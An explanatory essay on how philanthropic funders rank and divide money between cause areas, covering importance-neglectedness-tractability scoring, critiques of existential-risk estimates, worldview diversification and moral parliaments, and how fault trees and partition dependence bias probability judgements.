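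Returns can also increase for a while. A field's second researcher may be more useful than its first because the two can check each other's work. 80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are more likely within organisations than across whole problem areas. To cover such cases, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder replace neglectedness with "leverage", which describes how work already under way changes the value of additional work.

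Measuring neglectedness by total spending also fails when some of the existing work does harm. If half of a $100 million budget for pandemic preparedness pays for experiments that make viruses more dangerous, the area looks moderately crowded. But at most half of that spending is useful, and the experiments may have made the problem larger. More money spent in the same proportions could make things worse, while money to stop the experiments might be unusually valuable, and a single neglectedness score cannot represent both cases.

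Additional funding also does less good as spending grows. Coefficient Giving reports that lead poisoning kills over 1.5 million people a year but attracted only $10–15 million of annual philanthropy before the organisation launched a fund in 2024. The fund spent $42 million in its first year. If total spending roughly quadrupled and returns are logarithmic, the next dollar does about a quarter as much good as before. Expected future effort matters too. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues for working earlier, and on risks that might arrive early, partly because more people will probably work on the later ones.

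### Adding scores instead of multiplying them

Many organisations use a weighted sum like the one described earlier instead of multiplying, with ratings from, say, 1 to 5. This is reasonable when people want each criterion for its own sake, such as lives saved and fairness between regions, but nobody wants tractability for its own sake. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes Open Philanthropy's three criteria as proxies for cost-effectiveness in areas where estimating it directly is too difficult or error-prone, "not as a separate set of desiderata". A vast, neglected but insoluble problem rated 5, 5 and 1 would get an unweighted total of 11 out of 15, although money spent on it would achieve nothing.

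80,000 Hours also adds its scores, but they are logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. Every two points represent a factor of ten. A problem that scores 24 is a hundred times as promising as one that scores 20, but someone who reads the scores as linear will think it is 20% better. A committee that divided its money between the two problems in proportion to their scores would give 55% to the first and 45% to the second.

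Weighting the criteria can put the wrong area first. Suppose area A scores 12 for importance, 4 for neglectedness and 4 for tractability, and area B scores 8, 10 and 4. The totals are 20 for A and 22 for B. The scores are logarithmic, with two points representing a factor of ten, so an extra dollar does ten times as much good in B. If a committee gives importance half the weight because it feels importance matters most, and gives the other two criteria a quarter each, A scores 8 and B scores 7.5. The order reverses because doubling the weight of one logarithmic score relative to the others has the same effect as squaring the quantity it measures, so a problem 100 times as large is treated as 10,000 times as large.

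Averaging scores can also mislead. If an area's importance is equally likely to be 6 or 14, the average score is 10. But the underlying quantities differ by a factor of 10,000, and their average corresponds to a score of about 13.4. Analysts should average the quantities first and then take the logarithm. The scale also can't represent an impossible task, which would need a tractability score of minus infinity. The lowest score, 0, stands for solving 0.01% of the problem. A perpetual motion machine that scored 14 for importance, 10 for neglectedness and 0 for tractability would therefore total 24, which in 80,000 Hours' table means that each extra worker saves 10,000 years of healthy life every year.

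Coefficient Giving has put "significantly more weight" on importance over the past decade, and somewhat less on tractability, which it finds hard to assess over the medium term. The strict formula has no weights to change, but an analyst can reasonably do something similar. If she can barely distinguish one area's tractability from another's, she should move both estimates towards a common value, so that differences in importance decide more of the ranking.

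### How far estimates of importance move

Importance has the widest range in the 80,000 Hours rubric. It can vary by a factor of up to 100 million, compared with a million for neglectedness and 10,000 for tractability. Estimates of importance differ widely even for the same reduction in risk. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, or about 10 billion years of life. In the rubric, the same cut is equivalent to saving 1,000 years of healthy life annually. Even if that benefit lasted a century, Bostrom's figure would be 100,000 times as large.

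In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that the largest estimates are inflated. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that additional happy lives make the world better, and he treats every existential catastrophe as an extinction.

His objection to Bostrom concerns cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time over a very long period. Bostrom's calculation assumes a billion-year future with a billion people alive at any time. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century must stay below about two in a million. Many people who work on existential risk put this century's risk at 15–20%. A "tiny" reduction in cumulative risk therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk in each of ten million centuries, very few of which people alive now control.

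Thorstad also objects that analysts ignore background risk. Preventing an engineered pandemic does less good if something else is likely to kill everyone soon afterwards. With a constant 20% risk per century, humanity can expect to last only about five centuries, counting this one, even if it avoids extinction now. He tests this on a model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in which spending $250 billion cuts biological risk by 1% and the population stays at ten billion for a million years. The model uses three estimates of how often a biological catastrophe would occur, and the table gives the cost of each year of life saved.

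| Biological catastrophes expected per century | Original model | Total risk of 20% per century | Same, but protection lasts only this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.125–5 | $50–200 | $250–1,000 |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

Thorstad estimates that good global health work costs about $100 per year of life, which is better than every figure in the last column. However, this result depends heavily on the 20% risk figure. If total risk is 1% per century and the protection lasts, the bottom row stays at $18–50.

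The remaining objection is that large estimates often assume as many people as the Earth, or the galaxy, could support. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries, and Thorstad cites a projection by Geruso and Spears of only 20 to 30 billion future people if such trends continue. He considers the replies that high-fertility groups will grow or that technology will make raising children easier, but answers that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that washing machines and disposable nappies did not stop the decline.

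The strongest reply to the first two objections is that risk may not stay constant. Thorstad describes a Time of Perils Hypothesis, on which existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, perhaps because humanity learns to manage dangerous technology. He doubts it, but a funder need not be confident of it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it is true and that humanity would then survive for nearly the whole million years, and a 99% chance that risk stays at 20%. The expected future after avoiding extinction then rises from five centuries to about 105. In the last column, the top row falls to roughly $12–48 per year of life, which is better than global health, but the bottom row falls only to about $1,700–4,800. The reply therefore works only on the most pessimistic estimate of biological risk. It also relies on a small chance of a very large benefit, which people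 should discount according to some theories of rational choice.

Another reply is that digital minds might multiply much faster than people. Thorstad agrees that this could matter a great deal, but notes that it would be a reason to make digital populations safe, even at the expense of human ones.

These disputes matter most when a funder compares existential risks with something else, such as malaria. The expected length of the future multiplies the importance of every extinction risk equally, so it largely cancels in a comparison between pandemics and AI. It does not cancel if one catastrophe would leave survivors under a permanent tyranny, or if the risks would arrive in different centuries.

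### Why defenders score anyway

80,000 Hours acknowledges that different assumptions can greatly change its results and that an incomplete model can mislead people who would have done better with common sense. It doesn't believe its own scores when they imply that some problems are 10,000 times as pressing as others. It still recommends scoring, because the differences between problems are often so large that even inaccurate measurements beat intuition alone. People's feelings respond poorly to scale, so a problem that affects a hundred million people rarely feels a hundred times as bad as one that affects a million.

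Its rule of thumb is to have reasonable confidence in a gap of four points (a hundredfold difference) or more, and to treat three or less as a close call. Suppose the typical error on each factor is one point (a factor of about three), the errors are independent, and there was no prior reason to favour either problem. The problem with a four-point lead is then the better one about 95% of the time. If the typical error is two points, this falls to about 79%, which is far better than chance but weak support for ignoring the lower-ranked problem. The top score on a long list is more likely than the rest to be too high by chance, so it deserves extra suspicion.

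Errors that many scores share, such as overestimating every risk from new technology, make the gaps less reliable than this. Unstated intuition is prone to the same errors, but other people have a chance to find them when scores are written down. Thorstad could show how background risk changed the biosecurity estimate because Millett and Snyder-Beattie had published their model, with a number for each step.

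## From a ranking to a set of areas

A ranking shows where one more dollar would do the most good. A funder with $100 million needs more than a ranking, because spending that much can change the order. If returns were constant, the top area would stay on top however much it received, and she should give it everything.

As the top-ranked area receives more money, its returns diminish until the next dollar would do more good in the area ranked second. In the best split, the last dollar given to each funded area does the same amount of good, and it would do no more good in any unfunded area. Otherwise, the funder could do more good by moving some money from one area to another.

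### Working out the shares

Suppose areas A, B and C have equal funding, and an extra dollar does good in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. If returns are logarithmic, the last dollar in an area does *v*/*x* units of good, where *v* is 6, 3 or 1 and *x* is the area's funding. The best split makes *v*/*x* equal across the areas, so each area's funding is proportional to *v*. With a budget of $100, A gets $60, B gets $30 and C gets $10, and the last dollar does 0.1 units of good in each (6/60, 3/30 and 1/10).

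Now suppose other funders already spend 60 on A and nothing on B or C. Total spending will be 160, ideally divided into 96 for A, 48 for B and 16 for C. A already has 60 of its 96, so the new funder should give 36 to A, 48 to B and 16 to C. B gets the largest grant even though A is the more valuable area. If the other funders were spending 200 on A, the new funder should give nothing to A, 75 to B and 25 to C.

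This assumes that the other funders don't react. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, which explains how the research organisation divides donations between funds, warns that a grant can draw new funders into a field or push existing ones out, and that there is little data on what they would otherwise have done. If the other funders take a dollar out of A for every dollar that arrives, the 36 in effect pays for whatever they support instead. The calculation also treats the areas as independent, although one group's clumsy lobbying can damage other groups' policy work.

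The shares depend heavily on how fast returns diminish. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy tended to treat returns to grantmaking as logarithmic, but in 2021 it modelled GiveWell's returns as diminishing more slowly. In that model, the value of the last dollar is inversely proportional to spending raised to the power 0.375, compared with a power of 1 for logarithmic returns. Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification*, guesses that in causes such as farm animal welfare or risks from advanced AI, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good, which corresponds to a power of about 0.7.

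The table applies these curves to the same three areas, with a budget of 100 and no other funders.

| Returns | A | B | C | Good lost by funding A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 60 | 30 | 10 | Infinite |
| Ten times the money does twice the good | 69.1 | 25.6 | 5.3 | 23% |
| Curve used for GiveWell | 85.8 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 6% |
| Constant | 100 | 0 | 0 | None |

The infinite loss is an artifact of the logarithm, which makes the first dollar in an empty field infinitely valuable. In real fields, work often can't start without a minimum sum, and C's share may fall below it. On the GiveWell curve, backing A alone loses only 6%, but backing B alone by mistake would lose 53%. A funder facing returns like these should worry more about identifying the best area than about fine-tuning the split.

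### When the disagreement is about values

Karnofsky uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. The set combines beliefs about facts, morality and how to handle uncertainty. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) adopted what he calls worldview diversification, which means putting significant resources behind every worldview it finds highly plausible.

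Part of his case rests on diminishing returns. Suppose one of ten worldviews looks five times as good as each of the other nine, and let *X* be the good that a tenth of the budget does under one of those nine. Splitting the budget evenly yields 5*X* + 9*X* = 14*X*. Giving it all to the best worldview only doubles that worldview's 5*X* to 10*X*. If the same curve of diminishing returns holds throughout, giving the best worldview about 53% does better than either, yielding 15.7*X*.

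But if the best worldview looked more than nine times as good as the others, concentrating on it would beat the even split, and some gaps may be much larger. Karnofsky's example compares saving a year of human life for about $100 with improving a year of a hen's life for about one cent. For someone who values the two equally, helping hens does 10,000 times as much good per dollar, while for someone who thinks hens don't matter, it does none. Few moral weights make the two options close. Some people argue similarly that the stakes in existential-risk work are high enough to make it the best choice, even if the case for focusing on the far future is more than 99% likely to be misguided.

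Karnofsky replies that he tends to think of the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable, partly because he doubts this way of calculating expected value. He admits he finds this kind of uncertainty hard to model. Readers who trust the calculations more than he does have little reason to accept this part of his argument.

His other argument doesn't need a common scale for comparing worldviews. If people with permanently different values had to agree on how to use resources before knowing who would be rich, they might agree that anyone who ended up with vastly more than the rest would put some money into the others' most important causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. On Karnofsky's rough curve, the rich person gives up about half of what they could have achieved by their own values, and everybody else gains far more than they could have achieved alone. This supports sharing, but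 it doesn't determine which worldviews belong in the agreement or how much each should get. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) suggested dividing capital into "buckets" for different worldviews. The size of each would depend on how credible the worldview is, how much is at stake if it is right, and what fairness agreements its holders might have made.

### The moral parliament

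A moral parliament is a more formal way to do this. Each worldview gets delegates in proportion to someone's credence in it (their degree of belief, from 0 to 1), and the delegates decide how to spend the money. The delegates can represent the members of a group or one person's conflicting views. Rethink Priorities built a Moral Parliament Tool on this idea, along with a portfolio builder that helps donors divide their giving under uncertainty. Users of the parliament tool choose the worldviews, the number of delegates for each, the available projects, and the decision rule.

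That rule can matter as much as the values. For example, a funder might give 60% credence to a worldview that counts only people alive today and 40% to one that also counts future generations. Under the first worldview, a million dollars does 10 units of good if spent on disease surveillance and 1 unit if spent on refuges. Under the second, it does 10 units if spent on surveillance and 1,000 if spent on refuges. These figures are invented, and returns are assumed to be constant.

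| Rule | How it works | Surveillance | Refuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Follow the worldview with the highest credence | 100% | 0% |
| Separate budgets | Each worldview spends a share equal to its credence | 60% | 40% |
| Nash bargaining | Maximise the product of the worldviews' gains, weighted by credence | 56% | 44% |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Average each project's value across worldviews, weighted by credence | 0% | 100% |

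(The bargaining row assumes that the worldviews get nothing if they fail to agree.) Expected choiceworthiness gives the whole budget to the minority because the minority sees so much more at stake. Rethink Priorities makes a similar point about a minority who place enormous value on saving lives. They have very little influence when the parliament takes the median view, but could have much more under expected choiceworthiness or approval voting.

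Since May 2026 the organisation has used a larger model of this kind to direct real donations. *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* (Rethink Priorities, 2026) describes a pooled fund that supports eight other funds, covering global health, lead poisoning, animal welfare, nuclear weapons, AI and biosecurity. The researchers first simulate how much good each fund does, then score the results under several worldviews that differ in how they value animals, the far future and risk. The model allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score after each step to reflect diminishing returns. It repeats this for each of six decision rules (nine at the launch) and averages the results, weighting each rule by the researchers' credence in it.

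Rethink Priorities acknowledges that small changes in how its researchers divide total extinction risk between AI, biological and nuclear threats can shift significant parts of the allocation. They therefore have less confidence in the split among the catastrophic-risk funds than in the rest. The allocation is also sensitive to how very unlikely successes are treated. One risk profile gives less weight to the best 2.5% of simulated outcomes. A project with a 2% chance of doing 1,000 units of good, and otherwise none, has an expected value of 20, but someone who ignored the top 2.5% completely would score it at zero. Many existential-risk projects have roughly this pattern of outcomes.

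Outsiders can change these inputs in a free quiz called Donor Compass. Nick Laing, commenting on the launch, worried that the researchers leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks, which matters in a model with so many subjective choices. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that the project's leader had started out in global health, and asked critics to point to specific inputs that looked wrong. This is a fair request, but a shared bias could also affect which worldviews and funds the team included.

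### Learning and keeping options open

A funder who is sure of her values and faces constant returns may still want to try a second area. Suppose the second area has a 10% chance of being five times as good as her current favourite and is otherwise worthless. Its expected value is half the favourite's, so it would get nothing under a simple ranking. But if spending 2 out of a budget of 100 on it would show whether it is better, she can spend the other 98 there if it is, and on the favourite if it isn't. If each unit spent on the favourite produces a value of 1, this raises her expected total from 100 to about 138.

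Trials in existential-risk work rarely give such clear answers. They can show whether capable people are available and whether a line of research produces anything, but seldom whether it lowered the risk. Karnofsky thinks funding several causes helps here too. If a funder backs a single long shot and it fails, the failure is weak evidence about her judgment. If she backs ten independent causes, each with a 20% chance of success, she has an 89% chance of at least one success, so ten failures would be a reason to doubt her judgment. He accepts that the benefit is limited, because the same people choose all ten causes in much the same way.

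Spreading funding across areas also keeps options open. A foundation may change its mind about which worldview is best, and it can't hire experts and build a field quickly. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, when the field was short of both talent and strategic clarity. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to what became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100. When better AI systems made experimental safety research more practical, Coefficient Giving could raise its grants for technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The early spending probably made this growth easier, though chief executives naturally write more about the bets that paid off.

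### The case for concentrating

Being unsure which area is best is not enough to justify splitting the money. If returns are constant and the funder aims to do the most expected good, the whole budget should go to the area with the highest expected value, even if it is only slightly ahead. Investors diversify because losing everything would ruin them, but Karnofsky points out that a philanthropist suffers no comparable penalty for achieving nothing. Funders who also want to limit their regret in the worst scenarios should state that as an additional aim.

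For small funders, even diminishing returns are a weak reason to spread their money. Suppose other funders already spend 30, 50 and 20 units on the three areas with values of 6, 3 and 1. The next unit of spending then adds 0.2 in value in A, 0.06 in B and 0.05 in C. A new donor could put 70 units into A before B became equally attractive, so anyone with less than that should fund only A. The field as a whole needs a balanced portfolio, but that doesn't require each donor to have one. If many donors make the same calculation at once, they will put too much into A, so it helps to know what the others are planning. Karnofsky himself says that worldview diversification does not make sense for an individual giving $100 a year, "or even $100,000".

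Expertise also costs money. Karnofsky found a huge benefit in having one person work full-time on a cause, supported by one to three colleagues who know it well enough to give informed feedback. If a specialist costs $200,000 a year, a fund with $2 million has $1.8 million left to grant after hiring one, but only $1 million after hiring five. Grants spread across five areas would then have to do 80% more good per dollar to match the total from one area. Berger says many of Coefficient Giving's best grants went to organisations that did not exist until its staff recruited a founder or, in effect, incubated them. He now wants more staff to take responsibility for a whole problem, which is hard for someone who covers five.

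Funders may also include areas just to look balanced. Karnofsky says a varied set of causes helps journalists understand a foundation's values and keeps the work interesting for staff, but that morale alone would not justify diversifying. The loss depends on how far the funder goes. In the logarithmic example, moving 5 units from A to C does as much harm as losing about 1% of the budget, while giving each area an equal third is like losing 18%. Farquhar and colleagues added two proposals to their shortlist for variety, which took only some research time, but funding unequal areas equally means giving up useful work.

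### How funders divide their money

Funders differ greatly in how far they spread their money. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) estimates the shares for 2025 across more than 70 organisations that direct donations according to cost-effectiveness. The figures are rough, and Moore used the AI model Claude to help produce some of them.

| | Global health | Catastrophic risks | Animal welfare | Climate change |
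|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 35% | 50% | 10% | Not given |
| GiveWell | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All organisations | 50% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| All except those two | 40% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The remainder is unknown or hard to classify. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell account for about 80% of the money, so the overall split mostly reflects their choices. Both are growing. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, and GiveWell expects its grants to rise from $418 million in 2025 to around $1 billion in 2026 (*Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026).

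Berger says Coefficient Giving has historically tried to equalise marginal returns "within and sometimes across cause areas", and that it still has to trade some budgets off against each other. He wants to shift attention from these trade-offs to more ambitious goals, since nearly all its funds have larger budgets in 2026.

Nenadov Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that Rethink Priorities' new fund distributed just over $700,000 in its first round, following the split worked out for $200 million. That sum is less than one step in the model, so diminishing returns could hardly justify dividing it. Disagreement between worldviews and the hope that much more money will follow are better reasons to divide it.

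The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to the investor Jaan Tallinn, concentrates its funding much more. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outside analysis of 89 grantees, estimates that $29.4 million of the $34.2 million in that round went to AI (86%) and $2.6 million to biosecurity (7%). Work on other catastrophic risks received about $161,000, or 0.5%. The analysis suggests that earlier rounds were more varied and included more work on nuclear war.

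Under the logarithmic rule, a lone funder who gave 86% to AI would have to value it about six times as highly as everything else combined. But this fund is not the only funder, and Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety were more than four times the size of the whole round. A fund of this size can be right to concentrate its grants. Whether AI was the right area depends on where the field as a whole was shortest of money, which nobody can tell from one fund's percentages.

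## How the choice of categories changes the judgement

The calculations so far have taken the list of areas as given, but somebody had to decide to treat AI as one area rather than three, or to group natural and engineered pandemics together. The way a problem is divided into categories, called a partition, affects the numbers people give even when their information stays the same. Psychologists first showed this in the 1970s, using a car as the example.

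### The car that fails to start

Engineers use fault trees to work out how a system could fail. The failure goes at the top, the main kinds of cause branch off below it, and more specific causes sit under each branch. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when branches are missing. The example was a car that won't start, a failure most drivers have met.

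The full tree had six named branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch covered "all other problems". The same researchers describe the task in a later chapter in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). They asked college students to think of 100 trips delayed because a car failed to start, and to estimate how many were due to each branch.

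One group of 93 students saw the full tree, and another group of 29 saw a version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Both groups read in the instructions that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility, which was why the tree had an "other" branch. A faulty ignition switch still keeps a car from starting when the tree has no ignition branch, so the share of failures assigned to it should move to "all other problems".

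| Branch | Full tree | Shortened tree, if students had moved the missing causes to "other" | Shortened tree, actual answers | Full-tree answers, rescaled after deleting three branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 26.4% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 19.3% | 30.9% | 31.6% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | – | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | – | – |
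| Mischief | 5.1% | – | – | – |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% |

"All other problems" should have risen by 39 percentage points to 46.8%, but it rose by only about six, to 14%. The last column shows the result of deleting the three branches and scaling up the rest to total 100%. These figures almost match the students' answers, so on average the students answered as if starter motors, ignition systems and vandals no longer caused problems.

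A third group of 26 students saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches. They should have given "Other" 61.1% but gave it 22.7%, so they moved 28% of the missing branches' share to that category.

Professional mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, did better. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the first shortened version. Their figure for "other" rose from 6% with the full tree to 21.5% with the shortened one, but it should have reached 44.1%, so they moved only about 41% of the missing share to "other". Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, though the mechanics did miss more than half of the missing share in their own trade. Groups this small can't settle how much expertise helped.

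In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failure less likely overall than people who saw the full tree. If the same holds for existential risk, a shorter list of dangers would make the total danger look smaller and the listed dangers look like a larger part of it.

Fischhoff and colleagues also tried other changes to the tree. Adding more detail under the branches had only small effects, but when they presented one branch as two, people judged that set of causes to be more important.

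The researchers compared the groups with each other, not with garage records of how often batteries really fail. These experiments therefore show that the groups' answers were inconsistent, but not which tree gave the better answers.

### Forgetting, redefining or trusting the tree

Researchers spent the next 16 years debating why people overlooked the missing causes. The original team attributed it to availability, the habit of judging something likely when examples come easily to mind. People can easily think of examples when they see a specific branch listed, but think of very few when they see "all other problems". In 1988 Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo found a similar bias among experienced hospitality managers who judged a fault tree from their own industry, and the two researchers also favoured availability as the explanation.

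Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in the same year that people may be redefining the categories. If the tree has no branch for the starting system, a driver might reasonably put a corroded starter connection under "battery", since both are electrical. The driver has remembered the cause but put it in a branch the experimenters didn't intend.

The published averages allow a rough check. If people were redefining categories, the branches most closely related to the missing ones should have grown most. Among the students who saw the first shortened tree, the shares for battery, fuel and engine problems all grew by similar factors, between 1.5 and 1.65, which looks more like forgetting. Among the mechanics, the battery's share grew by less than a fifth while the fuel system's more than doubled. Mechanics know which faults produce similar symptoms, so they may have redefined categories more,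 but with groups of 13 and 16 people the difference could also be chance.

A third explanation is that people trusted the tree and drew a sensible conclusion from a misleading diagram. A student might think that nobody would leave the ignition out of a fault tree for a car, so whatever is missing must be minor.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, designed an experiment to separate the effects of credibility, availability and ambiguity. They varied the credibility of the cover story, had people generate causes to measure availability, and had them sort causes into categories to measure ambiguity. Availability was a broad threat to people's estimates. Ambiguity added to the problem whenever the designers could not remove it from the causes or the categories. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, even though people had clear expectations about what a believable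 tree looks like.

The result on credibility may not carry over to published lists of existential risks. Readers have more reason to trust a list from a well-known institute than a handout in a psychology laboratory, and they may well assume that its compilers checked for gaps. Existential risks are also harder to sort into unambiguous categories than car faults are. If a list has "engineered pandemics" but no entry for AI, some people will put an AI-designed virus under pandemics and others under "other", so their totals won't be comparable.

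### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account that covers the fault trees and much else. In *Support Theory* (1994), they propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

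*P*(A, B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

where *s* is support. The theory's main assumption is that "unpacking" a description, by spelling out its parts, tends to increase its support. If A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then

*s*(A) ≤ *s*(A₁ or A₂) ≤ *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂)

Under the first inequality, naming the parts adds support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had neglected or makes them more vivid. Under the second, judging the parts one at a time and adding up the results gives at least as much support as judging the named parts together.

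Suppose someone gives "a biological catastrophe this century" a support of 2 and "no such catastrophe" a support of 8. The judged probability of a catastrophe is 2/10, or 20%. An analyst then replaces the first description with "a catastrophe from a natural pandemic, a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack", which raises its support to 3 and the probability to 3/11, about 27%. If the analyst instead lists the vaccines, border closures and treatments that could prevent a catastrophe, the support for "no such catastrophe" rises from 8 to 10 and the probability falls to 2/12, about 17%. An advocate could move the figure by ten points without new evidence by choosing which side to describe in detail.

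The fault-tree results follow directly. "All other problems" is about as packed as a description can be, so the ignition system loses most of its support when it is moved into that category.

Experienced search planners show the effect too. In one experiment, 32 men who had planned searches for missing people considered a fictional case. Some of them first went through five ways the lost person could have left the search area. They then gave a higher probability that he was outside it than those who had gone through scenarios in which he was still inside. That difference could determine whether a search team keeps looking in the same place.

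The theory also predicts subadditivity, which means that the probabilities people give for the parts will add up to more than the probability they give for the whole. Tversky and Koehler found this pattern to be stronger when people judge the probability of a single case than when they judge frequencies. Asking for frequencies is difficult with existential risk, because a question about how many times in a hundred humanity goes extinct is hard to take literally. It also wouldn't remove the problem, since the fault-tree task already asked for frequencies.

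Tversky and Koehler's theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below that, and their own theory extends Tversky and Koehler's instead of replacing it. Because the totals can differ from 100%, an analyst can't assume that asking a yes-or-no question gets rid of the problem.

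### The pull towards an equal split

Categories also matter because people who have to divide 100% among several possibilities seem to start by giving each an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, who reported this in their 2005 paper *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, call the starting point an "ignorance prior" and the resulting bias "partition dependence".

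A simple formula describes it. The judged share of a risk is a weighted average of what the person believes and what an equal split would give:

judged share = *w* × believed share + (1 − *w*) × (categories the risk fills / all categories)

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this form. Suppose an expert believes that one risk accounts for 40% of total existential risk, and belief gets 70% of the weight. (The 70% is illustrative.)

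| How the list shows the risk | Calculation | Judged share |
|---|---|---|
| One of three categories | 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 1/3 | 38% |
| One of six categories | 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 1/6 | 33% |
| Three of five categories | 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 3/5 | 46% in all |

The expert's belief is the same in every row. If the risks are equally tractable, the logarithmic rule for dividing money would give this risk $33 million of a $100 million budget under one list and $46 million under another. The $13 million difference comes from how the categories were listed, and whoever listed them probably didn't notice the effect.

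The effect is much larger, relative to the risk, when the probability is small. A question such as "Will this cause an existential catastrophe by 2100?" has two answers, so an equal split gives each 50%. If an expert believes the probability is 1%, and puts 98% of the weight on that belief and 2% on the equal split, the estimate is 0.98% + 1%, almost double what the expert believes. When a foundation asks a separate specialist about each risk, every estimate can be too high in this way, and the total will exaggerate the danger even if the ranking of the risks is unchanged.

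*Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, a 2003 paper by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, shows that two questions about the same event can suggest different partitions through their wording alone. Asking how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week suggests two possibilities, so an equal split gives Sunday a probability of one half. Asking how likely it is that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven, so an equal split gives one seventh.

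Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated the experiments behind this finding with 603 Americans recruited online. Their study was a Registered Report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data. They describe the replication as mostly successful. Most of the scenarios showed the effect, though more weakly than in the original experiments, but one item from the first study and all of the fourth gave no consistent support. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The bias appears to be real, but the original papers probably overstate its size.

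A leaning towards an equal split can't explain the whole fault-tree result. If the full-tree answers reflect what the students believed, "other" deserved 46.8% in the first shortened tree. An equal split among that tree's four categories would have given it 25%, so a student who leaned towards an equal split should have answered between 25% and 46.8%. The average was 14%. The mechanics' 21.5% is also below 25%. Something else, most likely availability, must have pushed "other" down further. In their discussion of the fault trees, Fox and Clemen argue the converse, that the older explanations can't fully account for partition dependence. Both effects may well distort a short list of risks with an "other" entry.

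Random error could produce part of the same pattern. Suppose someone misremembers one case in ten, whether or not the event happened. An event that happens 5% of the time will then seem to happen 14% of the time (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95%), because there are many more non-events to misremember as events. Each rare category is overestimated a little, so dividing a risk into several rare categories increases its estimated total. Averaging the answers of many experts would not help, since the errors push all of them upwards.

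### Taking the equal split out again

If the formula is roughly right, analysts can remove much of the bias by asking only questions with the same number of categories and subtracting one answer from another. The equal split adds the same amount to each answer, so the subtraction cancels it.

Suppose an expert believes that risks A, B and C account for 40%, 25% and 35% of the total, again with 70% of the weight on belief and 30% on an equal split. An analyst who asked for all three shares at once would get 38%, 27.5% and 34.5%. Instead, she asks for A against everything else and gets 0.7 × 40% + 15% = 43%, then asks for "A or B" against everything else and gets 0.7 × 65% + 15% = 60.5%. Subtracting the first answer from the second cancels the 15% from the equal split and leaves 17.5% for B, which is 0.7 × 25%. The same method gives 28% for A and 24.5% for C. The three differences add up to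 70%, and dividing each by that total recovers the expert's beliefs of 40%, 25% and 35%.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses this principle to develop a correction for quantities such as prices or temperatures, and presents preliminary evidence that the correction reduces partition dependence. The arithmetic above removes the bias completely only because the example fits the formula exactly. Real experts may change how much weight they give their beliefs from one question to the next. Subtracting one uncertain answer from another also combines their errors. If those errors are independent, subtracting and then dividing by 0.7 gives a result whose typical error is about twice that of a single answer. The method therefore works better for a few large categories than for many small ones.

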